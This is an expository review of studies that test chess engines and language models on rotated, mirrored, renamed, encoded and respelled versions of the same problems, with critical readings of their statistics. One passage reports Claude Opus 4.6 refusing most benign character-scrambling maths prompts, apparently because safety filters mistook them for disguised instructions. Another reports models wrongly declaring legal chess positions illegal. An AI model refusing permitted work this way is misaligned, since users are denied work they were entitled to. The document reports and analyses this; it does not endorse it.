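In the original position, White gives checkmate by moving the rook (R) up the left edge to the top row. In the rotated position, the rook gives the same mate by moving down the right edge to the bottom row. Rotating the board leaves the position's value unchanged (invariant) and rotates the best move with it (equivariant). The board part of the second FEN is that of the first read backwards. If White also had a pawn on its starting row, the half turn would put that pawn one step away from becoming a queen, and the two positions would no longer be equivalent.

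Chess programs usually score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +150 means White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half, and a negative score means Black is ahead.

### Checking answers nobody can mark

The true value of most chess positions is unknown, and the best programs play far better than any person who might check them. Software testers have a method for such cases, called metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs have the right relation to each other. Méndez and colleagues applied it to chess programs in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023). Fluri and colleagues write the general form as

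$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\implies Q\big(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots\big).$$

When two inputs to a program are related in a specified way, their outputs must also be related in a specified way. In the mirror test, the program must give a chess position and its mirror image equal or nearly equal evaluations.

A violation proves that at least one output is wrong, though not which one. Passing the test proves much less because consistent answers can all be wrong, as with the flip rate.

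### Six language models, seven test sets

Hu, Cao and colleagues ran metamorphic tests on six language models in *Beyond Accuracy* (December 2025, substantially revised November 2026). Each model evaluated seven sets of 500 items, with the chess engine Stockfish 16.1 as the reference. Four of the sets are designed to pair equivalent forms: 180-degree rotations of pawnless positions, left-right mirrors, colour swaps, and positions given both in FEN and in prose. The other three contain positions one move apart, illegal positions, and positions with a forced move.

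Under the prompt's instructions, the models had to give a centipawn score and White's chance of winning, or an error message if the position was illegal. They had to answer from White's point of view even if the board appeared rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped, keep any reasoning internal, and return only the result.

Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if its two evaluations, after reversing the sign for colour swaps, were within 300 centipawns of each other. That is a generous margin, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. The table shows the share of all 500 pairs that fell within it.

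| Model | Half turn, no pawns | Left-right mirror | Colour swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% |

Changing the notation mattered much less than changing the board. The prose version listed every piece with its square, along with the side to move and the castling rights. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of these pairs, Claude on 94.4%, DeepSeek on 93.0%, Kimi on 88.2% and Gemini on only 59.8%. Grok's two scores for the same position differed by an average of 476 centipawns, the largest difference of the six models. Most of the models therefore had little trouble with the string of letters and digits itself. However, the prose kept the same square names, whereas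 rotating or mirroring the board changes them.

In one colour-swap pair, Stockfish scored the original position at −447 and the swapped position at +425. Claude gave −450 for both, which closely matched Stockfish on the original but favoured the wrong side in the swapped position. DeepSeek gave −150 and +150, which are consistent with each other but only about a third the size of Stockfish's scores.

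### Missing answers

Hu and colleagues also computed the average difference between the two evaluations in each pair. On the rotation set, this average gives a very different impression from the share of consistent pairs because, for most models, it leaves out most of the pairs. It excludes any pair in which an evaluation is missing or is so extreme that it signifies forced checkmate. The next table breaks down the 500 rotated pairs.

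| Model | Within 300 | Further apart | Checkmate-level score | One or both missing | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 178 | 627 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 345 | 726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 272 | 855 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 210 | 997 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 387 | 1,047 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 125 | 2,531 |

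The average includes only the first two columns of pairs, so it covers 366 pairs for GPT-5.1, 48 for Claude and 32 for DeepSeek. Claude is the most stable model by this measure, and GPT-5.1 is four times worse. But the two have almost the same share of consistent pairs, and Grok, which is second from last on the average, has the highest share. GPT-5.1's average is so poor partly because the model usually gave two ordinary scores, so its disagreements were counted. The averages also cover different positions, since at most 32 of GPT-5.1's 366 pairs can also be in DeepSeek's average.

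This distortion is large enough to change the overall ranking. GPT-5.1 has the lowest average difference, 186 centipawns, across the mirror, colour-swap, notation and one-move-apart sets. Including the rotation set would drop it from first place to fifth. Without the rotation set, the ranking by stability matches the ranking by agreement with Stockfish, except that GPT-5.1 and Claude swap first and second place.

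Hu and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the share of consistent pairs alongside any average. However, a refusal or a failed request lowers this share as much as a large contradiction does. The full breakdown is more informative than either number.

Many of the missing answers were refusals. According to Hu and colleagues, the models often declared the rotated positions illegal, although they were legal. Strictness about the rules doesn't fully explain this, since DeepSeek rejected only 44.2% of the positions that were illegal. It gave White a winning score in one illegal position with a white pawn on the first row, which no white pawn can reach. At the other extreme, Gemini rejected 96.0% of illegal positions, but it left an evaluation missing in 29% of the mirrored pairs.

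### Problems with the test positions

The rotation set has three weaknesses, and they affect different conclusions.

Hu and colleagues made the pawnless positions by deleting the pawns from other positions. The half turn is still valid, but the boards are very unusual, with many pieces facing each other across open lines. Such positions are probably often lopsided, and centipawns are a poor measure of agreement in lopsided positions. Fluri and colleagues note that −200 means a likely loss and +200 a likely win, while +200 and +600, which are equally far apart, both mean a likely win. Some of the pairs that failed the 300-centipawn test may therefore have scores that favor the same side. This also applies to pairs with checkmate-level scores, since +10,000 and +30,000 mean much the same thing.

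Deleting the pawns also makes the rotation set hard to compare with the others. GPT-5.1 fell from 73.2% on mirrored pairs to 2.8% on rotated ones, but the two sets use different positions, so the rotation may not account for the whole drop. Because every orientation of a pawnless board is valid, mirroring the same pawnless positions would show how much of the drop comes from the half turn and how much from the missing pawns. Asking for each evaluation twice would also help separate the effect of the half turn from chance.

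The test's second weakness is that 223 of the 500 rotation pairs are not strictly equivalent, because the original position had castling rights and a rotated board can't have them. But even if we discard those pairs and assume all 53 of Grok's consistent pairs were among the remaining 277, its share would be only 19%, and the other models' shares would be lower.

Castling rights could have affected the mirror set more, because 349 of its original positions had them. GPT-5.1, for example, failed on only 134 pairs, all of which could in principle be among those 349. But the colour swap is exact whether or not castling is possible, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek did about as well on it as on mirroring, while Claude did somewhat better on it. Castling rights therefore probably explain little of the inconsistency.

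The third weakness is that Stockfish's own evaluations of paired positions agreed only approximately. On the colour-swap set, Hu and colleagues allowed them to differ by up to 60 centipawns. A small disagreement between a model's two scores would therefore mean little, but the 300-centipawn margin is five times that allowance.

None of the six models gave stable centipawn scores to pawnless boards and the same boards rotated by 180 degrees. All six also appear to have been inconsistent on a substantial share of colour-swapped positions, where the symmetry is exact and the boards still have their pawns. The results don't support the claim that Claude handles rotation best or the claim that GPT-5.1 handles it worst. They also don't show that rotation is harder than mirroring in general, or whether the trouble with unfamiliar boards reflects memorisation.

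### Engines are inconsistent too

Fluri and colleagues had already found violations in Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, two chess engines that play far better than any person, so this failing is not peculiar to language models. Both engines search through possible continuations and evaluate the positions they reach.

Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 pawnless positions without castling rights, in which each side had the same four pieces. They compared each position with its rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. Evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. The table gives the share of positions with differences above each of three thresholds. Some rows come from smaller samples.

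| Engine | Positions searched per evaluation | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 400 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela | 1,600 | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Stockfish, neural evaluation | 81,000 | 7.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Stockfish, hand-written evaluation | 81,000 | 25.9% | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| Stockfish, hand-written evaluation | 4.1 million | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The two engines' figures aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily than Leela does. Within each engine, more search meant fewer violations. The clearest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same evaluation method. Searching about 50 times as many positions cut the share of differences above 0.25 from 12.4% to 1.2%. With 81,000 positions searched, Stockfish's neural evaluation produced less than a third as many differences this large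 as its hand-written one.

Leela was much more consistent when Fluri and colleagues swapped the colours in 400,000 positions from master-level games. Only 0.4% of the evaluations differed by more than 0.05, compared with 20.2% for pawnless boards. This gap resembles the language models' results, but part of it comes from the scoring. The pawnless test took the largest difference over several versions of each position, while the colour-swap test compared each position with only one other version.

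A deliberate search can find inconsistent positions more often than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues searched for boards that Leela evaluated differently after a half turn, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines the most inconsistent positions it has found. When Leela searched 1,600 positions per evaluation, the algorithm raised the share of differences above 0.5 from 0.05% on random positions to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

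### Why deeper search helps Stockfish

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), traced Stockfish's inconsistencies to their source. They first reproduced the results of Méndez and colleagues, who had set Stockfish to look ahead ten half-moves (five moves by each side). All four strong players they interviewed considered this depth too shallow for any purpose.

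Stockfish can score rotated or mirrored versions of a position differently because the order in which it lists legal moves doesn't rotate or reflect with the board. That order can change which lines it explores, since it skips lines that can't improve on what it has already found and uses rules of thumb to drop or shorten lines that look unpromising.

To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish to list the moves in matching order for a position and its mirror image. At a depth of ten half-moves, this eliminated 95.4% of the differences on random positions and about two thirds on positions from real games. They conclude that the inconsistency results from how the search works and is not a bug. Fluri and colleagues are still right that at least one of the two scores must be wrong, but an error in a quick estimate doesn't mean the program is broken.

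The rules of thumb matter less as the search deepens. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish stops using each of its pruning techniques beyond a certain depth, so it later examines lines it skipped early on. Martin and colleagues tested the effect on 200 realistic positions, searching each for up to 15 minutes. For every position, they found no more violations beyond a certain depth.

Searching deeper did not always make Stockfish more consistent. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, its evaluations of the original and colour-swapped versions agreed at most depths from 12 to 19 half-moves, disagreed badly at 20, and became stable only after 25. On the original study's full set, which included random positions and checkmate problems, increasing the depth from 10 to 20 didn't reduce violations overall. On random positions, the median difference fell to zero but the mean rose slightly,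 because in about 3% of cases Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version and missed it in the other. A few checkmate scores can dominate the average, as with the language models.

### Would more computation help a language model?

More search makes Stockfish consistent because its evaluations of both versions of a position approach the same true value. As it examines more lines, the order in which it searches the moves matters less. A language model that reasons for longer might improve for a similar reason, if it works through enough of the same continuations in both versions. Hu and colleagues' results provide little evidence about this, because their prompt allowed no written reasoning and they used a version of Grok without a reasoning mode. All six models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

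Unlike a chess engine, which starts with an exact record of the board, a language model has to work out from the text where the pieces are. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) found that a base language model often got this wrong in both of the board representations tested, for example by misidentifying a piece or its square. If a model misplaces a rook after the board is rotated 180 degrees, calculating further will mostly make it evaluate the wrong position more carefully.

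A model could also use extra computation to write out the board and check it, which would address the misreading directly. In the same paper, training the model to write chess commentary substantially reduced its errors about where the pieces stood. But it still had trouble tracking the board over longer sequences of moves, which deep search requires.

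## Relabelled, reordered and re-encoded problems

An algebra problem can be rewritten in ways that keep its structure, although it can't be rotated like a grid or a chessboard. These rewrites differ in how much extra work they give the solver.

| Change | Original | Changed version | Extra work for the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Find *x* if *x* + 3 = 7. | Find *daybreak* if *daybreak* + 3 = 7. | ignore what the name suggests |
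| New order | Ann is taller than Bo. Bo is taller than Cy. | Bo is taller than Cy. Ann is taller than Bo. | connect the facts in another order |
| Reversible encoding | Add two and six. | ddA owt dna .xis | decode the text first |
| Another subject | A car drives at 50 km/h for 2 hours. How far does it go? | A current of 50 amperes flows for 2 seconds. How much charge passes? | know a different law |

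The first three changes produce equivalent forms if the new names don't clash with old ones and the original order carries no meaning. Moving a problem to another subject doesn't produce an equivalent form.

### Encoded competition problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. They told the models how to reverse each change, except for one that needed no explanation, and asked them to recover the original text before solving the problem. The changes fall into four groups:

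- *Substitutions* put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, redefine words (so that "most" means "least", for example), or write *p* as 3(*p*).
- *Reversals* reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word.
- *Grid encodings* write the text along a path through a grid, such as a zigzag or the edge of a rectangle.
- *Interleavings* mix the problem with a second one, alternating lines, words or single characters, and the model has to solve only the first.

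Interleaving adds irrelevant material as well as rearranging the text, so it tests more than decoding. The grid encodings are closer to the rotated puzzles. Two of them write the text in a "snake" that reverses direction at each turn, either row by row or column by column. Here is "WHAT IS 6 TIMES 7?" in both, with underscores for spaces:

```
By rows      By columns
WHAT_I       WISIM?
IT_6_S       H__TE7
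MES_7?       AT6_S_
```

The row version keeps neighbouring letters together, though every second row runs backwards, while the column version separates almost all of them. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with rows and 65% with columns, and the open-weight Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. Gemini, a leading model in April 2026, therefore had trouble with columns, as GPT-4 did in grid puzzles, even though it could reason at length before answering.

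Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across all 13 changes. The average drop was 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open-weight models. All eight models handled the substitutions fairly well. The open-weight models did much worse on the reversals and grid encodings. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored zero when single characters were interleaved or arranged in a zigzag.

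### Refusals and cut-off answers

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, about as much as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that required manipulating individual characters, and Golikov and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. They suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to disguise forbidden instructions, though they didn't test this.

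A refusal is a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. Leaving refusals out of Claude's score would also distort the comparison, because Claude mostly refused the encodings that other models found hardest, so its remaining answers would come mainly from the easier changes. It would be fairer to compare all the models only on the prompts Claude answered and to report its refusal rate separately.

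Answers that reached the 32,000-token limit also counted as wrong. When Nemotron-7B had to read a problem from the edge of a rectangle, it wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so the limit probably cut off many of its attempts. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the problems, or it might only have written longer wrong answers.

The 32,000-token limit explains less of Qwen3-30B's failure on the column snake. Its answers averaged 13,000 tokens, so at most about 40% of them can have reached the limit. It solved only about 1% of the problems, so most of its failures must have been wrong answers that ended before the limit.

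Decoding can also lower accuracy by filling the model's context with text. Golikov and colleagues tested this by putting several unchanged problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on it than when given a single problem. So even when a model decodes a problem correctly, it may lose some accuracy because it starts the mathematics after thousands of tokens of other work.

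Golikov and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. In the models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier problems while the model solved the last one. This shows that the models were still using the earlier problems, but not that this caused the errors.

### New names and new settings

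Renaming variables gives a model nothing to decode. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 18 models on 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, and on five altered versions of each. One problem asks for the proportions of a buoy with volume *V*, radius *r* and height *h*. Four of the versions change only the names:

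- descriptive names, such as *radius* for *r*
- unrelated words, such as *monument* for *r*
- misleading names, such as *surfacearea* for the volume
- garbled strings, such as *qzxwvtnp* for *r*

The fifth version, which Hao and colleagues call a kernel rewrite, changes the mathematical setting but keeps the overall plan of the solution. The buoy has one cone instead of two, and the best ratio of height to radius is about 1.55 instead of 0.89. No fixed rule turns the first answer into the second, so the new problem is related to the original but not equivalent to it.

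The next table gives the percentage of problems that five of the models solved.

| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Misleading names | Garbled names | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

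Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness is applying a plan in a new setting, and that stronger models have it too. This holds when the drop is measured in percentage points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 19% of its original score in the new setting, while Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o lost about half of theirs, so Gemini, the stronger model, held up much better in relative terms.

Some of the new settings are also harder. Hao and colleagues had another model compare the difficulty of the two problems in each pair without seeing any test results. It rated 537 rewrites equally hard, 487 harder and 27 easier. On the 537 equally hard pairs, the average loss was 3.4 points, compared with up to 2.0 points for new names on the same problems. Since the average loss over all 1,051 pairs was about 10 points, the loss on the remaining pairs must have averaged about 17. The new setting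 itself does seem to lower scores, but most of the overall drop comes from pairs that the model did not rate equally hard.

Renaming looks much more damaging by another of their measures. The median model missed 40% of the problems it had originally solved once the names were changed, and 70% once the setting was changed. Scores fell by only a few points after renaming because models also solved many renamed problems that they had missed in the original form. The next table shows these losses and gains per 100 problems, calculated from the published figures and averaged over the 18 models.

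| Change | Solved before, missed after | Missed before, solved after | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Garbled names | 10.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| New setting | 16.2 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

Each model attempted each version only once, so many of these changes are probably due to chance. Descriptive names hardly affected the average score, yet models still missed more than 8% of the problems they had solved before. This is a rough estimate of how often their answers would change even if the form stayed the same.

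Hao and colleagues also tried to find out why renaming causes failures. They took problems that a model had solved in the original form but missed after the change, and gave the model the opening of an expert's solution. It then solved significantly more of the renamed problems than when it was just asked again, though more than half remained unsolved. The expert's opening made no significant difference in the new settings. An opening from the model's own earlier, correct solution, with the names updated, didn't reliably help with the renamed problems.

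That last result is some evidence against the view that the models mainly lose track of which name stands for what. The model's own opening already uses the new names correctly, so it should help the model keep track of them. The expert's opening also supplies a good first idea, and many failures on renamed problems may come from not finding one, which can happen on any attempt.

Garbled names still lower the scores of newer models. On a sample of 100 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with garbled names and from 56.6% to 32.9% in the new setting. The two original scores differ because Hao and colleagues counted only problems with a valid answer to both versions, which excluded 15 problems from the first comparison and 24 from the second. The two drops are therefore measured on slightly different sets of problems.

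### Graphs with new numbers, orders and formats

A graph's text can change in several of these ways at once, because it depends on how the nodes are numbered, how the edges are listed and what notation is used. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) varied these one at a time on 49 tasks with 100 graphs each. It compared two small general Qwen models, versions of both with extra training on graph problems (called G1), and two larger open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

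Renumbering the nodes reduced the accuracy of the specially trained G1 models more than that of the original Qwen models. One task shows how this can happen. The solver has to pair off as many nodes as possible in a graph whose nodes form two groups, with edges only between the groups. In the benchmark's data, one group always had the numbers 1 to *x* and the other had the rest. A model could therefore learn to identify the groups from the numbers instead of from the edges, and this shortcut doesn't work once the nodes are randomly renumbered.

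By another measure, the G1 models were less sensitive to numbering than Qwen. Herbst and colleagues gave each graph ten random numberings, and on tasks with numerical answers, G1's answers generally varied less. Both findings can hold because replacing the benchmark's numbering with a random one removes the shortcut, while switching between random numberings doesn't. G1 is also right more often, which reduces variation because correct answers to the same question agree. Herbst and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better performance, not to a general insensitivity to numbering.

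Shuffling the edges makes the problem more work to solve. In a list sorted by node, many of a node's neighbours appear together, but in a shuffled list the model has to search the whole list for them or sort it first. The G1 models' performance again fell the most. Shuffling had less effect with adjacency lists, which give each node's neighbours in one place whatever the order. Writing the graph as a matrix of zeros and ones often reduced performance a lot, perhaps because a matrix is so much longer.

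The larger models' accuracy varied less across notations. gpt-oss-120B scored 88% in three of the four notations tested, which included plain text, a data format and Python code. The standard deviation of its accuracy across notations averaged 3.5 points per task, compared with about 6 for the Qwen models and 10 for the G1 models. Most of G1's variation came from one Python format that was also difficult for other models. Size may not explain the difference, since the gpt-oss models belong to another family and were much more accurate overall, which left less room for their scores to vary.

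### Recognising a match and answering equally well

Most of the experiments so far give a model one form of a problem at a time. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) gave models two graphs together and asked whether the graphs were isomorphic, meaning identical except for the numbering of their nodes.

In 400 pairs, the two graphs were different. In 100 of these pairs, the graphs had the same number of nodes and edges and the same number of edges at each node, so they could not be told apart by counting. In another 400 pairs, the second graph was a renumbered copy of the first. The models had to answer with a label and no written reasoning. The table gives the range of accuracy across three notations and two prompts, one short and one that explained isomorphism and warned that node numbers are arbitrary.

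| Model | Different graphs | Renumbered copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.5–100% | 0–18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0–0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5–100% | 2–39.2% |

A program that always answered "different" would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to those scores. Llama's results varied greatly with the notation. With the longer prompt, it recognised 39.2% of the copies when the edges were given as two parallel lists of endpoints, 31.5% when they were given as pairs, and 4.5% as a matrix.

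A model that can detect matches at all should answer "same" more often for copies than for the different graphs that counting can't separate. With the longer prompt, averaged over the notations, Llama answered "same" for 25% of the copies and 1% of those different pairs. It evidently had some ability to tell them apart, but strongly preferred to answer "different". GPT-4o-mini answered "same" for 15% of the copies and 12% of the different pairs, so it barely distinguished them. The longer prompt seems mostly to have made it answer "same" more often.

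Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test pairs in which both graphs were written identically. If a model rejected even those pairs, its difficulty would be with the question or the answer labels, not with renumbering.

Recognising that two forms are equivalent is a different ability from answering equally well on both. To recognise that two graphs are the same, a model must match the nodes of one to those of the other, with about 3.6 million possible matchings for ten nodes, whereas it can count the edges of each graph separately. A model could therefore count correctly in both, with a form gap and flip rate of zero, and still classify the graphs as different.

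Conversely, a model might recognise that two graphs match when it sees them side by side but miscount the edges when it sees one of them alone. Voting over relabelled graphs doesn't require the model to recognise that they are the same graph, because a program keeps track of the labels. The low scores on renumbered copies are good evidence that these three models couldn't identify isomorphic graphs without written reasoning, but they don't show how much renumbering would change the models' answers to other questions.

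### Famous puzzles with new contents

Renaming lowered performance far more in a study of two well-known logic puzzles. The "Einstein" and "Zebra" puzzles describe five houses with clues such as "the Norwegian lives in the first house", and the solver must work out the contents of a five-by-five grid. For their Mystery-Zebra benchmark, Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, made 19 versions of each puzzle with the same logical structure. Some only reworded the clues. Others replaced whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies, or kept the categories and replaced the items in them, such as yellow with azure.

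GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini filled in the grid of the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories, the two models filled in about 20% of the cells correctly, as expected from random placement within each category. They did equally badly when the categories stayed the same and only the items changed. The models had probably memorized the published solution, which appears on many websites. Extra decoding work can't explain the drop, because the new clues were in ordinary English.

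DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did well when up to two categories were replaced but became erratic when more were. When only the items in the Einstein puzzle changed, its average came from one good attempt and two poor ones. In partly altered grids, it made mistakes only in the altered rows.

On the Zebra puzzle, seven of the nine models did worse on the familiar version found online than on one in which Beyer and Reed had merely reworded the clues in a uniform style. Beyer and Reed suggest that the passive sentences in the original were harder for the models.

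The experiment used only two source puzzles, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Beyer and Reed also excluded answers without a properly formatted grid, whereas Golikov and colleagues counted every unfinished answer as wrong. A model that often failed to produce a grid would score higher under the first rule than under the second.

### Languages in unfamiliar spelling

Linguistics competition puzzles give sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to infer the grammar. A model that already knows the language can skip the inference. To prevent this, *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) respells 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad in up to six ways each.

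Letters in these problems can't be swapped freely, because the grammar often depends on them. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. A respelling has to keep such pairs of vowels together, or the rule becomes much harder to find. Experts therefore wrote separate respelling rules for every problem. Each problem can be solved without undoing the new spelling.

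The best models scored about 59% on the original problems and at most 48% on the respelled ones. Scores fell most for some widely spoken languages, dropping by an average across all models of 59 points on the Japanese problem and 57 on the Italian one. Among the harder problems, the loss was larger for languages with more speakers. This suggests the models were using what they already knew about the languages.

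Khouja and colleagues found support for this explanation when they removed the information needed to solve the problems. On questions that are hard to guess, GPT-4o still answered 7% correctly in the original spelling, but only about 1% in the new spellings. In one case it translated an English sentence into Welsh. Scores also fell by a similar amount on five problems that the Olympiad had not yet published, so the models can't have been relying only on memorised answers.

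Unfamiliar spelling may make a problem harder even for a solver who wasn't relying on prior knowledge. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either the original or the respelled version of one of six easier problems, and those given the respelled version scored 5.7% lower. On the same six problems, respelling lowered the models' average score by 8.6%, but reasoning models lost only 5.8%, about the same as people. For these easy problems at least, the reasoning models' loss doesn't suggest that respelling affects them more than it affects people.

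Khouja and colleagues also considered whether unusual letter sequences split into unhelpful tokens. They put dashes between the letters, or made every letter its own token. Neither change raised the score of Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model. But that model scored only 8.7% on the original problems and 5.0% on the respelled ones with normal tokens, so its results are a poor guide to how tokenisation affects a model that can solve most of the problems.

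GPT-5's score fell from 48% to 29% when only its worst result across the versions of each question counted. Some of this drop is probably due to chance, as with other scores that count only the worst result.

### The same procedure in another science

*IsoSci* uses 144 pairs of problems that require the same procedure but different facts. It tests what a model gains from a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning should help with both problems in a pair if it improves how the model carries out the procedure, but it may help with only one if it helps the model recall a particular fact.

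*IsoSci* compares a reasoning set-up with a standard one in five cases, two of which use the same model with reasoning switched on and off. It counts a gain when the reasoning set-up solves a problem that the standard one misses. In 63 of the 69 problem pairs with a gain, the gain appeared on only one of the two problems. *IsoSci* concludes that 91% of the gains depend on knowledge.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because chance would produce the same pattern. The five comparisons, each with 288 problems, had 75 gains in total. If these had fallen on problems at random, only about two pairs would have had gains on both problems, and 97% of the pairs with any gain would have had one on only one problem. The actual share was slightly lower, at 91%, which if anything may reflect some shared improvement, but six pairs with gains on both problems are too few to establish it.

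The differences between the same model with reasoning on and off also look like chance. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed with reasoning off, but missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved eight it had missed and missed nine it had solved.

Qwen3-32B's overall score also depends heavily on how often it failed to finish or to give a readable answer. Its accuracy was 37% on all 288 problems, but 54% on the 194 for which both of its modes gave valid answers.

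Some of the pairs are also flawed. In one of the paper's examples, one problem has water flowing through a pipe that widens from 2 to 3 centimetres in diameter, and the other has gas diffusing through a membrane whose area grows from 4 to 6 square centimetres. The pipe problem takes an extra step, squaring the ratio of the diameters, because only the membrane problem gives the areas directly.

In another example, the task is to find the probability that the average of 36 measured concentrations falls within a certain range. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both this problem and its partner, but the numbers in this problem give about 0.878. A model that solved both problems correctly would get credit for only one and would appear to have a gap in its knowledge.

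### Which changes cost most

The kind of change doesn't determine how much a model's score falls. Replacing names with garbled strings lowered GPT-4o's Putnam score by 1.8 points, while replacing the items in the Einstein puzzle lowered its score on that puzzle by nearly 80 points. Both changes only rename things, but GPT-4o could solve few Putnam problems to begin with, and it apparently knew the solution to the original Einstein puzzle.

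Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the problems and models stay the same. In the clearest one, Golikov and colleagues found that scrambling characters lowered the performance of open-weight models much more than substituting words did, at least with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The difference was small for GPT-5.4, whose performance fell little on average. In the Putnam problems, a new setting lowered performance more than new names did for nearly every model, but part of that difference arose because the problems were harder.

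Stronger models often lost less performance when a problem's form changed. This held for the leading models on encoded AIME problems, except when Claude refused to answer, and for the reasoning models on respelled linguistics problems. In the graph experiments, special training did not make up for a lack of general ability, and the G1 models depended most on the format they had practised.

These results can't be combined to rank the changes by how much they lower performance. One study scores whole answers and another scores cells in a grid. Some count missing answers as wrong and others leave them out. Few repeated the original problems to measure how much scores vary by chance, and no single group of models was tested in every study. A ranking would require testing the same models on the same problems in every form, with several attempts at each, and counting refusals and unfinished answers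 separately. Even then, it would apply only to problems about as familiar to the models as the ones tested.

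## What a lower score on new forms says about memorisation

When a model scores lower on new forms of a task than on the original, people often conclude that it had memorised the original. That is sometimes right, but a drop can have at least three causes:

- *Recall.* The model met this particular task in training and reproduces its answer or solution.
- *Format-bound skill.* The model can solve tasks of this kind, including ones it has never met, but only when they are written in a familiar way.
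- *Reading cost.* The model can solve the task in either form, but the new form takes more work to read or decode, and the extra work causes errors.

The difference matters to anyone using a model on a new problem. A model that relies on recall will do badly on it in any format. A model whose skill is tied to the familiar format will do well if the problem is in that format, and so will a model that only has trouble reading the new format.

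### From a form gap to memorisation

The usual argument is that a model that solved the task from its structure would score equally on every form, because they all share that structure. On this argument, a model that scores lower on new forms did not solve the original from its structure, and so must have memorised it.

The case for memorisation is strongest with puzzles like the Einstein puzzle, on which GPT-4o dropped to chance when Beyer and Reed replaced the items in the clues. The new clues were as easy to read as the old ones and kept the same format, so neither harder reading nor a skill tied to the format explains the drop well. By far the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o had been recalling the published solution.

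Most score gaps between forms are less clear-cut, because a solver that reasons from structure can still score lower on a new form if it misreads more symbols. Suppose a solver has to read 50 symbols correctly in each task and reasons perfectly in both forms. If it reads each symbol correctly 99.9% of the time in the familiar form and 99% in the new one, it will solve 95% of the tasks in the familiar form and 61% in the new one.

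The drop itself may also be an artefact of how researchers chose the tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each puzzle in any form, and a researcher keeps only the puzzles it solved as first written, its score will fall from 100% on those originals to about 50% on new forms of them, even though the form makes no difference.

A real drop in score, on a new form that is hardly any harder to read, shows at most that the model relied on something in the original text besides the task's structure. That could be a memorised answer or a habit that works on any task written the same way, so the drop alone does not establish memorisation.

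### A small model with nothing to recall

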